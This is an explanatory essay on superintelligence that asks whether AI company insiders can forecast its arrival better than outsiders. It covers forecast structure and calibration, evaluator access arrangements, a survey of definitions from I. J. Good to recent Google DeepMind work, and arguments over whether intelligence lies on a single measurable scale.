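# Superintelligence and whether insiders can foresee it

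## The question and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. No AI system fits that description yet. Leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, employ people who work daily with models and experimental results that the public sees months later or never. Many of these people say that superintelligence is close. They may be right because of what they have seen, or they may be no better than anyone else at predicting when something nobody has built will arrive. The question is whether this access lets them foresee superintelligence better than others can, and by how much.

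The question "by how much" needs a unit, and Buck and Anders offer one in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They imagine a crystal ball that shows Buck, a well-connected researcher outside the companies, everything he would otherwise learn some number of months from now. They ask how far ahead it would have to reach for him to value it as much as a job at a frontier AI company, with all the private information that comes with the job. His median guess is 2.5 months, close to the median view of the company staff he has asked. He admits this is a guess and would like somebody to run a proper survey. The estimate also measures how much information helps a person make AI go well, not how much it improves a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. But it gives a sense of scale, since the advantage amounts to weeks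 while forecasts of superintelligence range from next year into the 2030s and beyond.

### AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks, though writers set different thresholds for it. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes AGI as the level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks, while *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (Second Thoughts, 2025) reserves the term for AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, regardless of how it works. Superintelligence, like AGI, is defined by ability, but its threshold is far above the human level.

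AI could be transformative without being AGI or a superintelligence. For example, a system that did nothing except design materials and chemical processes might do it so well that energy became almost free and whole industries closed within a decade, yet it could not draft a contract or teach a class. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2035 and someone who thinks superintelligence by 2035 is absurd may therefore be predicting the same events.

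The word "superintelligence" needs care because people have begun to use it for much less capable systems. An American executive order of 29 September 2026 directed the government to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026). Used that way, the term might cover even a spam filter. Forecasters also use the word loosely, though less so. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post on how people revised their forecasts that autumn, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the usual meaning to be AI that does approximately everything better than you do, but he also applies the word to a system that can take over only AI research. It is therefore important to check which kind of system each forecast date refers to.

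### What a forecast contains

A forecast that people can dispute or later score has a milestone, a resolution criterion and a probability distribution. The milestone is the event being forecast, and the resolution criterion is the test for whether it has happened. The distribution, which people who work on AI call a "timeline", spreads probability over the dates on which the event might happen.

Choosing a different milestone can move the forecast date by years, even within a single model of AI progress. Mowshowitz lists half a dozen milestones that people use when they talk about timelines, including the first system with a given ability, the point when humans drop out of AI research, and the death of everyone. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (Isshiki) reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026) that the December 2025 version of the model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that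 forecasts AI development, gave central dates of May 2031 for largely autonomous software development and July 2034 for superintelligence. The group has since moved its forecasts much earlier.

Resolution criteria are hard to write. The same group defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The definition is clear, but no company is ever likely to face that choice, so nobody can observe which it would make. The forecasters therefore used METR's "time horizon" as a proxy. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and its time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated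 Coder, or whether any finite one does.

This uncertainty affects the forecast dates. Earlier in the year, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, partly because measured progress was faster. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he had also lowered the requirement, cutting the time horizon he thought necessary from three years of human work to one because a new model had impressed him.

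Here is a forecast with all its parts in place, invented so that the arithmetic stays simple. The milestone is an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and a named panel of judges will decide when it has arrived. A forecaster writes down:

| By the end of | Chance that the milestone has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% |
| 2029 | 30% |
| 2032 | 50% |
| 2040 | 75% |
| Ever | 90% |

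Her median is the end of 2032, the date by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not. Her 10% date is the end of 2027. A newspaper would probably report only the median, but anyone who has to prepare for the event should care a great deal about the one-in-ten chance that it comes almost at once. Her forecast has no average date because she gives a 10% probability to "never".

Now suppose 2027 ends and nothing has happened. She removes the 10% and scales up the remaining probabilities. Her new median is the date by which her old forecast gave 55%, which is around the middle of 2034 if she spreads her probability evenly between the rows of the table. The median has moved back by more than a year and a half, but she has made no mistake, because her original forecast implied a slip of this size. Critics often treat a slipping date as proof of a bad forecaster, which it sometimes is.

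Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of forty unrelated events a 10% chance, about four of them will happen. If twelve happen, her probabilities were too low. Nobody can run this check on superintelligence, which will arrive once or not at all, so a forecaster's calibration has to be judged from recorded predictions on other questions. Carlini, a researcher who surveyed people's predictions about AI in 2025, urged his readers to write down their answers before reading on because he considers forecasting the best way to check one's beliefs.

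Good calibration does not require much knowledge, though. Suppose forty AI products are due for release this quarter and ten ship on time. An outsider who knows only that a quarter of such products ship on time gives each one a 25% chance, and he is perfectly calibrated. An insider who has seen the test results gives ten of the products a 90% chance, and nine of them ship. She gives the other thirty about a 3% chance, and one ships. She is also calibrated, and her forecasts are far more useful. If insiders' private information improves their forecasts, those forecasts should be closer to 0% and 100% and still come true at the stated rate.

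In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would likely arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define the SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, which would call for much the same preparations as the forecast that it is likely.

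### Who sees what

An insider is a person with access to an AI company's non-public models, results, data or plans. That covers people with very unequal views.

The chief executive has the fullest view of one company, including its unreleased models, experiments, finances and plans, but can't see inside rivals' laboratories either. A technical employee sees less, because companies keep some projects from most of their own staff, but Buck and Anders estimate that such an employee closes more than half of the gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the chief executive. Often the employee simply learns about things earlier than outsiders do. For example, The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had still not released when METR described them in early November. Employees were already using the company's most capable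 internal model in their own work.

Outside evaluators who work under an agreement are a newer group. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, 2026). They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Other evaluators get less access. Those at the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's stated aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and a company understand about the company's systems (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. According to Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat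 Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026), this arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Evaluators are hard to rank against employees as insiders. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and hardly any employee can have experience with so many companies. But evaluators may be unable to pass on what they learn. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

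The well-connected researcher is further out, with no formal access but many contacts. Buck says he is in this position. He reads what the companies publish, follows the rumours and talks to their researchers all the time. His friends in AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but other researchers sometimes let slip something that sounds like a real secret. The best gossip about one company often comes from staff at another. The general public has the released models, the companies' reports and the news. Even the public can learn about unreleased models. Anthropic published evaluation results for its model Mythos one month after staff began using it, when it had no plan to release the model.

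Private information here means information that an insider has and a well-connected researcher does not yet have. The insider's lead over an ordinary newspaper reader would look larger, but much of that lead consists of things the reader could have found out. Buck's figure of 2.5 months is for someone with Buck's contacts.

### Three questions that people run together

An employee might spend a week with an unreleased model and then say publicly that superintelligence will arrive by 2029. A listener could doubt her for three reasons. She may not know anything that the rest of the world doesn't. If she does, she still may not be able to tell much about 2029 from a week with one model. And even if she can, the listener may see no reason to take her word for it. Each doubt needs separate evidence to resolve it.

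The easiest question to settle, at least in outline, is whether insiders know more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outsiders struggle to judge how fast AI progress is speeding up because most of the research happens inside the leading companies. That seems plainly right, but he also said in the statement that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and that it was hard to say exactly how much. Even a co-founder with access to internal data could not precisely measure the current speedup.

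It is much less clear whether such knowledge helps predict the distant future. Test scores for an unreleased model are good evidence about the next product, but a date in the 2030s also depends on electricity, chip supply and how fast companies can build data centres. In the December 2025 model, all three slow progress. The date may also depend on discoveries that nobody, inside or outside, has made. Insiders' advantage could still grow. Buck and Anders expect that a company whose AI is speeding up its own research, and which feels safely ahead, would have less reason to release its best models. Outsiders would then fall further behind, at a time when two months brought more progress than they do now.

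Whether outsiders should believe insiders depends partly on what insiders can show and what they stand to gain. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), complains that people with inside information had been saying loudly for some time that progress was speeding up, and that many outsiders changed their minds only when METR said so too. He thinks they should have listened earlier. He has a point, but the outsiders had a reason to wait, since METR does not sell the models. Insiders can also be sincere, work with a system every day, and still misjudge what it is doing for them. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was its use of a survey of how staff used the models, since METR's earlier research had shown that it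 is difficult to get calibrated answers to such questions.

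## What "superintelligence" has been taken to mean

Definitions of superintelligence published over the past sixty years all describe something more intelligent than people, but they differ over which people, at which tasks and by how much. Under these definitions, an AI company employee who says that superintelligence will arrive by 2029 could mean a program that beats every human expert at most desk work, or one that outperforms an entire field of research.

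### From Good to Bostrom

The oldest definition still in use comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". No computer he knew could do this. He credited machines with speed and accuracy at routine calculation and people with imagination, in a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. His argument that an ultraintelligent machine would design still better machines, in an "intelligence explosion", became more famous than the definition.

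Good's definition requires a machine to beat the best human in every field, including the best chess player at chess and the best diplomat at diplomacy. A machine that only matched the best human in each field would not qualify, even though no person has ever done that.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, was less exact. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted "entities with greater than human intelligence" but didn't specify at which tasks they would surpass humans, or by how much. The entities could be computer programs, but he also thought that large networks might "wake up" together with their users, that people might merge with their computers closely enough to count, or that biologists might improve the human brain.

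Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhumanity, and later writers kept the distinction. "Weak superhumanity" would be a mind equivalent to a human one but running much faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind, though he admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and plainly doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

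The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the word in general use today. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His list of fields names social skills and wisdom as well as creativity in science. Without social skills on the list, a system that was superb at proving theorems but could not follow a conversation might qualify. He left open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. In a mailing-list answer that August, Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, repeated the distinction between weak and strong superintelligence, including the dog example, but warned that the line between them might not be clear-cut.

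The now familiar definition, which includes the phrase "virtually all domains of interest", comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It compares the intellect with humans, no longer with "the best human brains", so a literal reader could take the comparison to be with an ordinary person, though Bostrom probably did not intend to set so low a standard.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

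The book also divides superintelligence into three forms. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's encyclopaedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the speed form as a system that does what a typical human mind can do, only much faster. A copy of a human mind running at a thousand times normal speed would finish an eight-hour working day in 29 seconds. If you thought for a minute before answering its question, the wait would feel to it like nearly seventeen hours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, mentions that such a mind might cope with the slowness of the world by being very small or by living in a virtual environment.

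A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. It can be improved by adding members or organising them better. It suits work that divides into parts, such as checking fifty thousand chemicals for toxicity, but not a proof in which every step depends on the one before. For this form, Bostrom required performance across many very general domains to vastly outstrip that of any existing cognitive system. Such systems include governments and companies, so a collective superintelligence has to be far better than them, not just better than a person.

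Quality superintelligence is the hardest kind to picture. In *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo describe a system at least as fast as a human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between people and other animals. No amount of extra time would let a chimpanzee draft a contract. Similarly, there may be problems that no human could solve in practice but that a better mind would find easy. One might imagine a system that grasps the workings of a whole economy as easily as people recognize a face, though any example a human can think of is bound to be a poor one.

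Quality seems to be a separate form of superintelligence from speed, at least as a way of improving a mind. Doubling a mind's speed halves the time it needs for every problem, while improving its quality can cut the time for one particular problem from longer than the age of the universe to an afternoon and barely affect the rest. This is the usual reply to the objection that a better mind is only a faster one. The objection is based on the fact that a person with enough paper and patience can carry out any computer program by hand, and so could in principle compute whatever a better mind computes.

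The forms also differ in what they are good at. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of searching the internet for a fact. A searcher who runs at ten times human speed will find it ten times sooner, but ten ordinary searchers will be only a little faster than one. Bostrom thought the differences would not last, because a superintelligence of any form could eventually build the other two forms.

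### Newer definitions

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed "Levels of AGI" in *Position*. The levels grade a system by how well it does tasks compared with people (performance) and how wide a range of tasks it does that well (generality). A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, so its English essays are compared only with those of people fluent in English. An "Expert" system reaches at least the 90th percentile. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the top level as "Superhuman", for a system that outperforms 100% of humans. A general system at that level is an artificial superintelligence.

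This bar is lower than it looks. A system's level depends on its minimum performance over *most* tasks, so it may be worse than people at a minority of them. It also only has to be slightly better than the best people in the world. Failing at physical tasks doesn't count against it, although the ability to learn new skills does count. Morris and colleagues rate what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it, because laws or public opposition might keep a very capable system out of use.

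Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, use a much stricter standard. In every cognitive domain, the system must either be better than all humans by a significant margin or be optimal, meaning that nothing could do better. People should also be unable to predict its mistakes. A superintelligence's estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun might be inexact, but if you could tell that it was 10% too low, the system would have missed something you knew and would not be superintelligent. Likewise, if a human can see a better way to reach the system's own goals, that is evidence against calling it a superintelligence.

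The word entered political campaigning in October 2025, when the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched an appeal reported in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The call itself does not define superintelligence, but a paragraph of context above it describes the companies' goal as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The organisers' press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), instead describes AI capable of outperforming all humans at *most* cognitive tasks, and omits "significantly". A system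 that narrowly outperformed everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks and did very badly at the rest would be banned under the press release's wording but not under the context paragraph's. The more than 71,000 people who have signed may therefore not all have been opposing the same thing.

Google DeepMind researchers have since set a stricter standard than their earlier one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) requires a superintelligence to exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The comparison is with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The system must reliably outperform this group in a tenth of the time or less. For a group of 20,000, that means improving on 200,000 person-years of work within one year.

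The date 2010 fixes the standard of comparison, which would otherwise rise as better tools made people more capable. In the extreme case, without a fixed date, a group of humans could always match a superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to the results. They rejected this definition, partly because it might set a far higher standard. They also thought it would mislead people into concluding that humans had become obsolete, when somebody would still have to decide which results were worth having.

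*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) contains an attempt to put the margin into a formula. For each family of tasks, one takes the average difference between the AI's score and that of a team of human experts, and divides it by the standard error of that difference:

m = (average AI score − average expert score) / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of tasks in the family and s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences. The AI passes a family if m reaches a threshold such as 2. A superintelligence must pass every family, show sustained, accelerating self-improvement, and score near the maximum on measures of coordination and of physical embodiment.

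This formula measures how sure one can be that the AI has a lead, not how large the lead is. Suppose the AI is ahead by half a point on a 100-point scale and s is 20. With 100 tasks, m is 0.25 and the AI fails. With 10,000 tasks, m is 2.5 and the AI passes with the same half-point lead, which cannot be what Good meant by "far surpass."

### Four conditions

Four separate conditions recur in these texts. Breadth is the share of tasks or fields in which the system has to excel. The margin is how far ahead it has to be. The comparison class is whom it has to beat, whether the median person, the best expert in each field, or humanity's institutions working together. Agency is the ability to pursue goals over long stretches without instructions for each step.

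| Definition | Breadth | Margin | Comparison class | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | All intellectual activities | Far ahead | Any individual | Not mentioned |
| Vinge | Unspecified | Any | Humans | Expected, not required |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field | Much smarter | Best human brains | Not required |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Virtually all domains of interest | Great | Humans; for the collective form, any existing cognitive system | Not required |
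| Alignment researchers' standard | All cognitive domains | Significant, unless play is already optimal | All humans and human groups | Usually assumed |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | Most cognitive tasks | Any | Every individual | Graded separately |
| Future of Life Institute, context paragraph | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significant | All humans | Not mentioned |
| Hardin | Most cognitive tasks | Any | All humans | Not mentioned |
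| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks | Better, in a tenth of the time | Tens of thousands of experts together | Not mentioned |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | Every tested family of tasks | Statistically significant | Teams of experts | Required |

The comparison class probably affects a forecast the most. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, one of the forecasting milestones, would meet Morris and colleagues' top level almost by definition. It could still fall far short of what Genewein and colleagues require, since outperforming each individual physicist is much easier than outperforming the whole field of physics. Sources also use the labels differently. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves "superintelligence" for intellectual feats beyond any human "or even collection of humans", and calls a system that performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at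 or beyond expert level "full AGI". Morris and colleagues would count much of what that essay calls AGI as superintelligence.

Agency is the condition writers most often leave unstated. A system that answered any question better than anybody alive, but did nothing between questions, could meet Bostrom's 1998 definition. Most people, however, picture a superintelligence as something that makes plans and carries them out. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates the "Levels of AGI" highly on this point because Morris and colleagues state that autonomy is a separate scale for how people and systems interact and doesn't affect the level a system earns.

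### Hard cases

The "Levels of AGI" table, as reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), lists the chess program Stockfish under "Superhuman Narrow AI", beside AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Stockfish beats every human at chess but can do nothing else, so it fails any serious test of breadth.

Stockfish may not even be superintelligent at chess. Readers who discussed the post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* brought up composed puzzles a couple of hundred moves deep in which every move is forced. A human can see the solution, but the engine is overwhelmed by the number of possible continuations. Stockfish easily beats humans if chess counts as one domain, but loses in a few domains if each kind of position counts separately. The same problem would arise in law or medicine,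 so "virtually all domains" means little until somebody decides how finely to divide them.

Tic-tac-toe causes the opposite problem. A careful child can play it perfectly, and two perfect players always draw, so no intellect could outperform the child. Read literally, Good's definition therefore rules out every possible machine. So does the rule that an AI must pass every tested family of tasks, if one of the families is tic-tac-toe. Definitions with qualifiers like "virtually" and "practically" avoid this problem, and the alignment researchers' standard addresses it directly by accepting optimal play. This is a small point, but many ordinary tasks also leave no room to outperform a competent human. A machine can add up a restaurant bill faster than a competent person, for example, but not more accurately.

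A human mind running a thousand times faster has only the advantage of speed. Vinge would call it weakly superhuman, and he expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. By Bostrom's definition it is a speed superintelligence. Under "Levels of AGI", its rating depends on whether the tests have a time limit and on whose mind it is, because a fast copy of an average person might never write a symphony that anyone wants to hear. It falls far short of the standard of Genewein and colleagues, since in a year it does a thousand years of thinking, which is half of one percent of the 200,000 expert-years in the example above.

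In 1998 Bostrom ruled out counting large companies as superintelligent, although they design aircraft and run payment networks, which no individual could do. He argued that a company is not an intellect and that in many fields it does much worse than a single brain. For example, you can't have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". *Superintelligence 5* adds that organisations are slow. If somebody steals chewing gum from a Target shop, an employee can react at once, but the company can't think the situation through in time. It can only have trained the employee beforehand, over months or years. The definition by Genewein and colleagues requires a superintelligence to outperform organisations of this size.

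A million coordinated AI agents might escape these objections. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances. Unlike employees, the instances can be exact copies, including their memories, and can share what they learn almost at once, so any one of them could hold the conversation that Bostrom found missing. A million agents working at expert level and ordinary human speed would also do a million years of work each year, five times the amount in the example.

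It is uncertain how much progress that work would produce. In the comments under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader estimated that significant advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists had grown by about the same factor. The reader blamed organisation, saying that scientists cannot absorb most of what other scientists produce. Another reader, who had worked on graphene, thought that the easy discoveries had run out, and said each experiment had to be far more complicated than the last. These are forum comments without published data behind them. Agents that share memories could do vastly better than human science if organisation is the bottleneck, but a million agents would run into much the same difficulty as a million people if discoveries get harder whoever makes them.

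By June 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, AI had produced a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. It had also proposed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups, written in the formal language of the proof checker Lean, and translated a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Few people could do any one of these things, and surely nobody could do all of them. Yet as of late 2026, the same kinds of system still fail at some ordinary work. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

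That verdict seems right under nearly every definition in the table. The models fall short on breadth, though their margin is already large in their best subjects. Their strengths also change quickly. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging", the lowest grade for an AI, at most other tasks, such as mathematics. Today's systems probably come closest to meeting the definition in Hardin's press release, because it covers only most tasks and requires no particular margin.

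### What companies mean by it

Companies have begun adding adjectives to "superintelligence". On 30 July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), a letter promising "personal superintelligence that empowers everyone". He had also said that superintelligence was "now in sight". Fortune (2025) called the term vague but said it typically refers to AI that vastly surpasses human capabilities in virtually all domains. Jackson (2025), however, reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is ‘Now in Sight’* that Zuckerberg emphasized what AI would do for the individual user.

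None of the older definitions depends on whom the system works for. "Personal" refers to the customer rather than to ability, so Meta could sell a very good assistant under this name without meeting any of the four conditions. Zuckerberg hoped that superintelligence would be "a tool for personal empowerment", whereas Vinge had thought that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, says in a comment in Hardin's press release that the companies use the word to mean AI that imitates people and makes a fortune from advertising.

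Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, introduced the company's phrase "humanist superintelligence" in a November 2025 essay. He used it to mean advanced AI that stays in the service of people, works within limits and tends to concentrate on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. This definition drops breadth, the condition the older writers insisted on most. By their standard, a system that diagnosed illness better than any doctor but did nothing else would be too narrow to count as superintelligence, as the chess engine Stockfish is.

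Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, calls a safe superintelligence its only product. Its founders announced that superintelligence was "within reach" but did not define it. OpenAI stays closer to the traditional sense. In 2023, its leaders described superintelligence as future systems dramatically more capable than even AGI, which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Together, these descriptions imply that superintelligence would far outperform humans and have a good deal of agency. The charter's definition also ties the idea to paid work, and Morris and colleagues object that this leaves out abilities, such as artistic creativity, that may have no well-defined price.

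## Whether superintelligence is one measurable thing

Calling one system more intelligent than another seems to assume that both can be placed on a single scale, as temperatures can. Cooking ability has no such scale. Most people would agree that a professional chef cooks better than a teenager, but nobody could say by how many units, and two good chefs may each be better at different dishes. If intelligence is more like cooking, "far exceeds human intelligence" may not describe a definite point that AI could pass, and it would be unclear what event forecasters were trying to date.

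### The case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject a single scale with narrow AI below humans, AGI level with them and superintelligence above. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and a system can be excellent at one kind of goal in one kind of environment and very bad elsewhere. To get a single score, somebody has to list the tasks, give each a weight and combine the results. One scheme might give a system a score of 3.56, but there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different number.

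IQ tests don't show that a single score would work for AI. Language models already beat the average person on them, and nobody takes that as proof that they can do everything the average person can. Perhaps people who do well on the tests also tend to do well at other things, but any such correlation is among humans, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that even humans have one general ability.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that AI is likely to have "strange intelligence", which is superhuman in some domains and worse than human in others, with surprising errors even where it excels. In an example they discuss at length, otherwise reliable image classifiers mislabel photographs that researchers have altered too slightly for anyone to notice. Later experiments showed that the classifiers were responding consistently to features that people cannot see, though some critics had taken the errors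 as proof that the programs had not learned what the objects were. People also make perceptual errors, such as falling for optical illusions, and these are not taken as evidence that they lack general intelligence.

So neither one absurd mistake nor one brilliant test result shows how capable a system is overall. That seems right, and it makes it harder to judge whether superintelligence has arrived. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will keep some advantages for as long as AI's architecture differs from the brain's, which would make a true superintelligence unlikely. This argument is weaker, because a different architecture is a reason to expect uneven abilities, but even the weakest of those abilities could be above the human level.

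Critics of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* similarly argue that the book uses "intelligence" in three senses. Sometimes it means the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can. Elsewhere it means a quantity that rises along a single dimension. When Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, it means skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to achieve goals.

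The objection that intelligence is a bundle of separate skills is most damaging to the argument for an intelligence explosion. A machine better than people at every cognitive task would be better at designing AI, which is itself a cognitive task. But the conclusion that its intelligence would then grow exponentially only follows if intelligence is a single quantity. If it is a bundle of skills, the machine might become much better at writing training code and no better at negotiating.

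The explosion argument still holds in a narrower form that doesn't require intelligence to be a single variable. Feedback requires only that the skills used in AI research help produce a system with more of those skills. Growth might be slower than in Bostrom's picture, because the weakest necessary skill could hold back the rest, and diplomacy might not improve along with programming. Milestones like the Superhuman AI Researcher fit this narrower argument well because they concern only research.

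In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that what matters for society is power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern humans have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago, but they can alter the climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. An AI system could likewise become more capable without becoming correspondingly more powerful, because its power also depends on what people connect it to and let it do.

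Someone who finds superintelligence a useful concept can accept all this and still argue that capability is a major source of power, particularly if it includes strategy and persuasion. The distinction between capability and power still matters for forecasts, because a system could outperform every human expert in a company's tests while the world outside stayed much the same. AI could also be transformative without being superintelligent.

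### Beating everyone at everything

One reply to the single-scale objection is that superintelligence doesn't need a single scale. If a machine beats the best human in every domain, it scores higher overall however anyone weights the domains. The invented example below compares two AI systems, A and B, with the best human score in each domain. Those human scores may come from different people.

| Domain | A | B | Best human |
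|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 98 | 80 | 75 |
| Programming | 96 | 82 | 78 |
| Medical diagnosis | 94 | 88 | 85 |
| Negotiation | 40 | 80 | 76 |
| Political forecasting | 72 | 40 | 35 |
| Average | 80 | 74 | 69.8 |
| Minimum | 40 | 40 | 35 |

A has the higher average, and the two systems tie on the minimum, which is a system's score in its worst domain. Only B passes the domain-by-domain test, because it beats the best human in all five domains. The minimum is misleading here because A's 40 in negotiation is a dismal result, while B's 40 in political forecasting is better than any human's.

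The average also depends on the weights. If negotiation counts twice, B's average rises to 75 and A's falls to about 73, so the order reverses. The domain-by-domain result stays the same under any weights, and also if an examiner re-marks one of the tests on a different scale, as long as better performances still get higher marks. This answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel, because no Model Y can overturn that result.

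However, the test doesn't show which of two systems is closer to superintelligence when both fail, or how far past the threshold a system has gone. Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" therefore needs a separate margin for each domain. The result also depends on how finely somebody divides the domains, as the argument over Stockfish and chess puzzles showed. If somebody split "negotiation" into "negotiating with strangers" and "negotiating with children", B might fail one of them.

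### A formula for intelligence

A more ambitious reply is to supply the missing weights. The computer scientists Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter did this in 2007 with a measure they called universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, described as a rule for choosing the next action from everything it has observed so far.
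- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in the environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen reference computer.
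- Υ(π), the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight, so an environment with a 5-bit description has a weight of 1/32, while one that needs 15 bits has a weight of 1/32,768. An agent has to do well in many environments to get a high score, but the simple ones count for far more. The formula gives every agent a single number, and because it doesn't refer to humans, it avoids the complaint that tests of general intelligence favour whatever our species is good at.

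Nobody can compute that number. The sum has infinitely many terms, and there is no general method for finding K. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those may run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. One can estimate the score by testing an agent on a sample of short programs, as Legg and Joel Veness did in 2011, but this covers only a tiny part of the sum.

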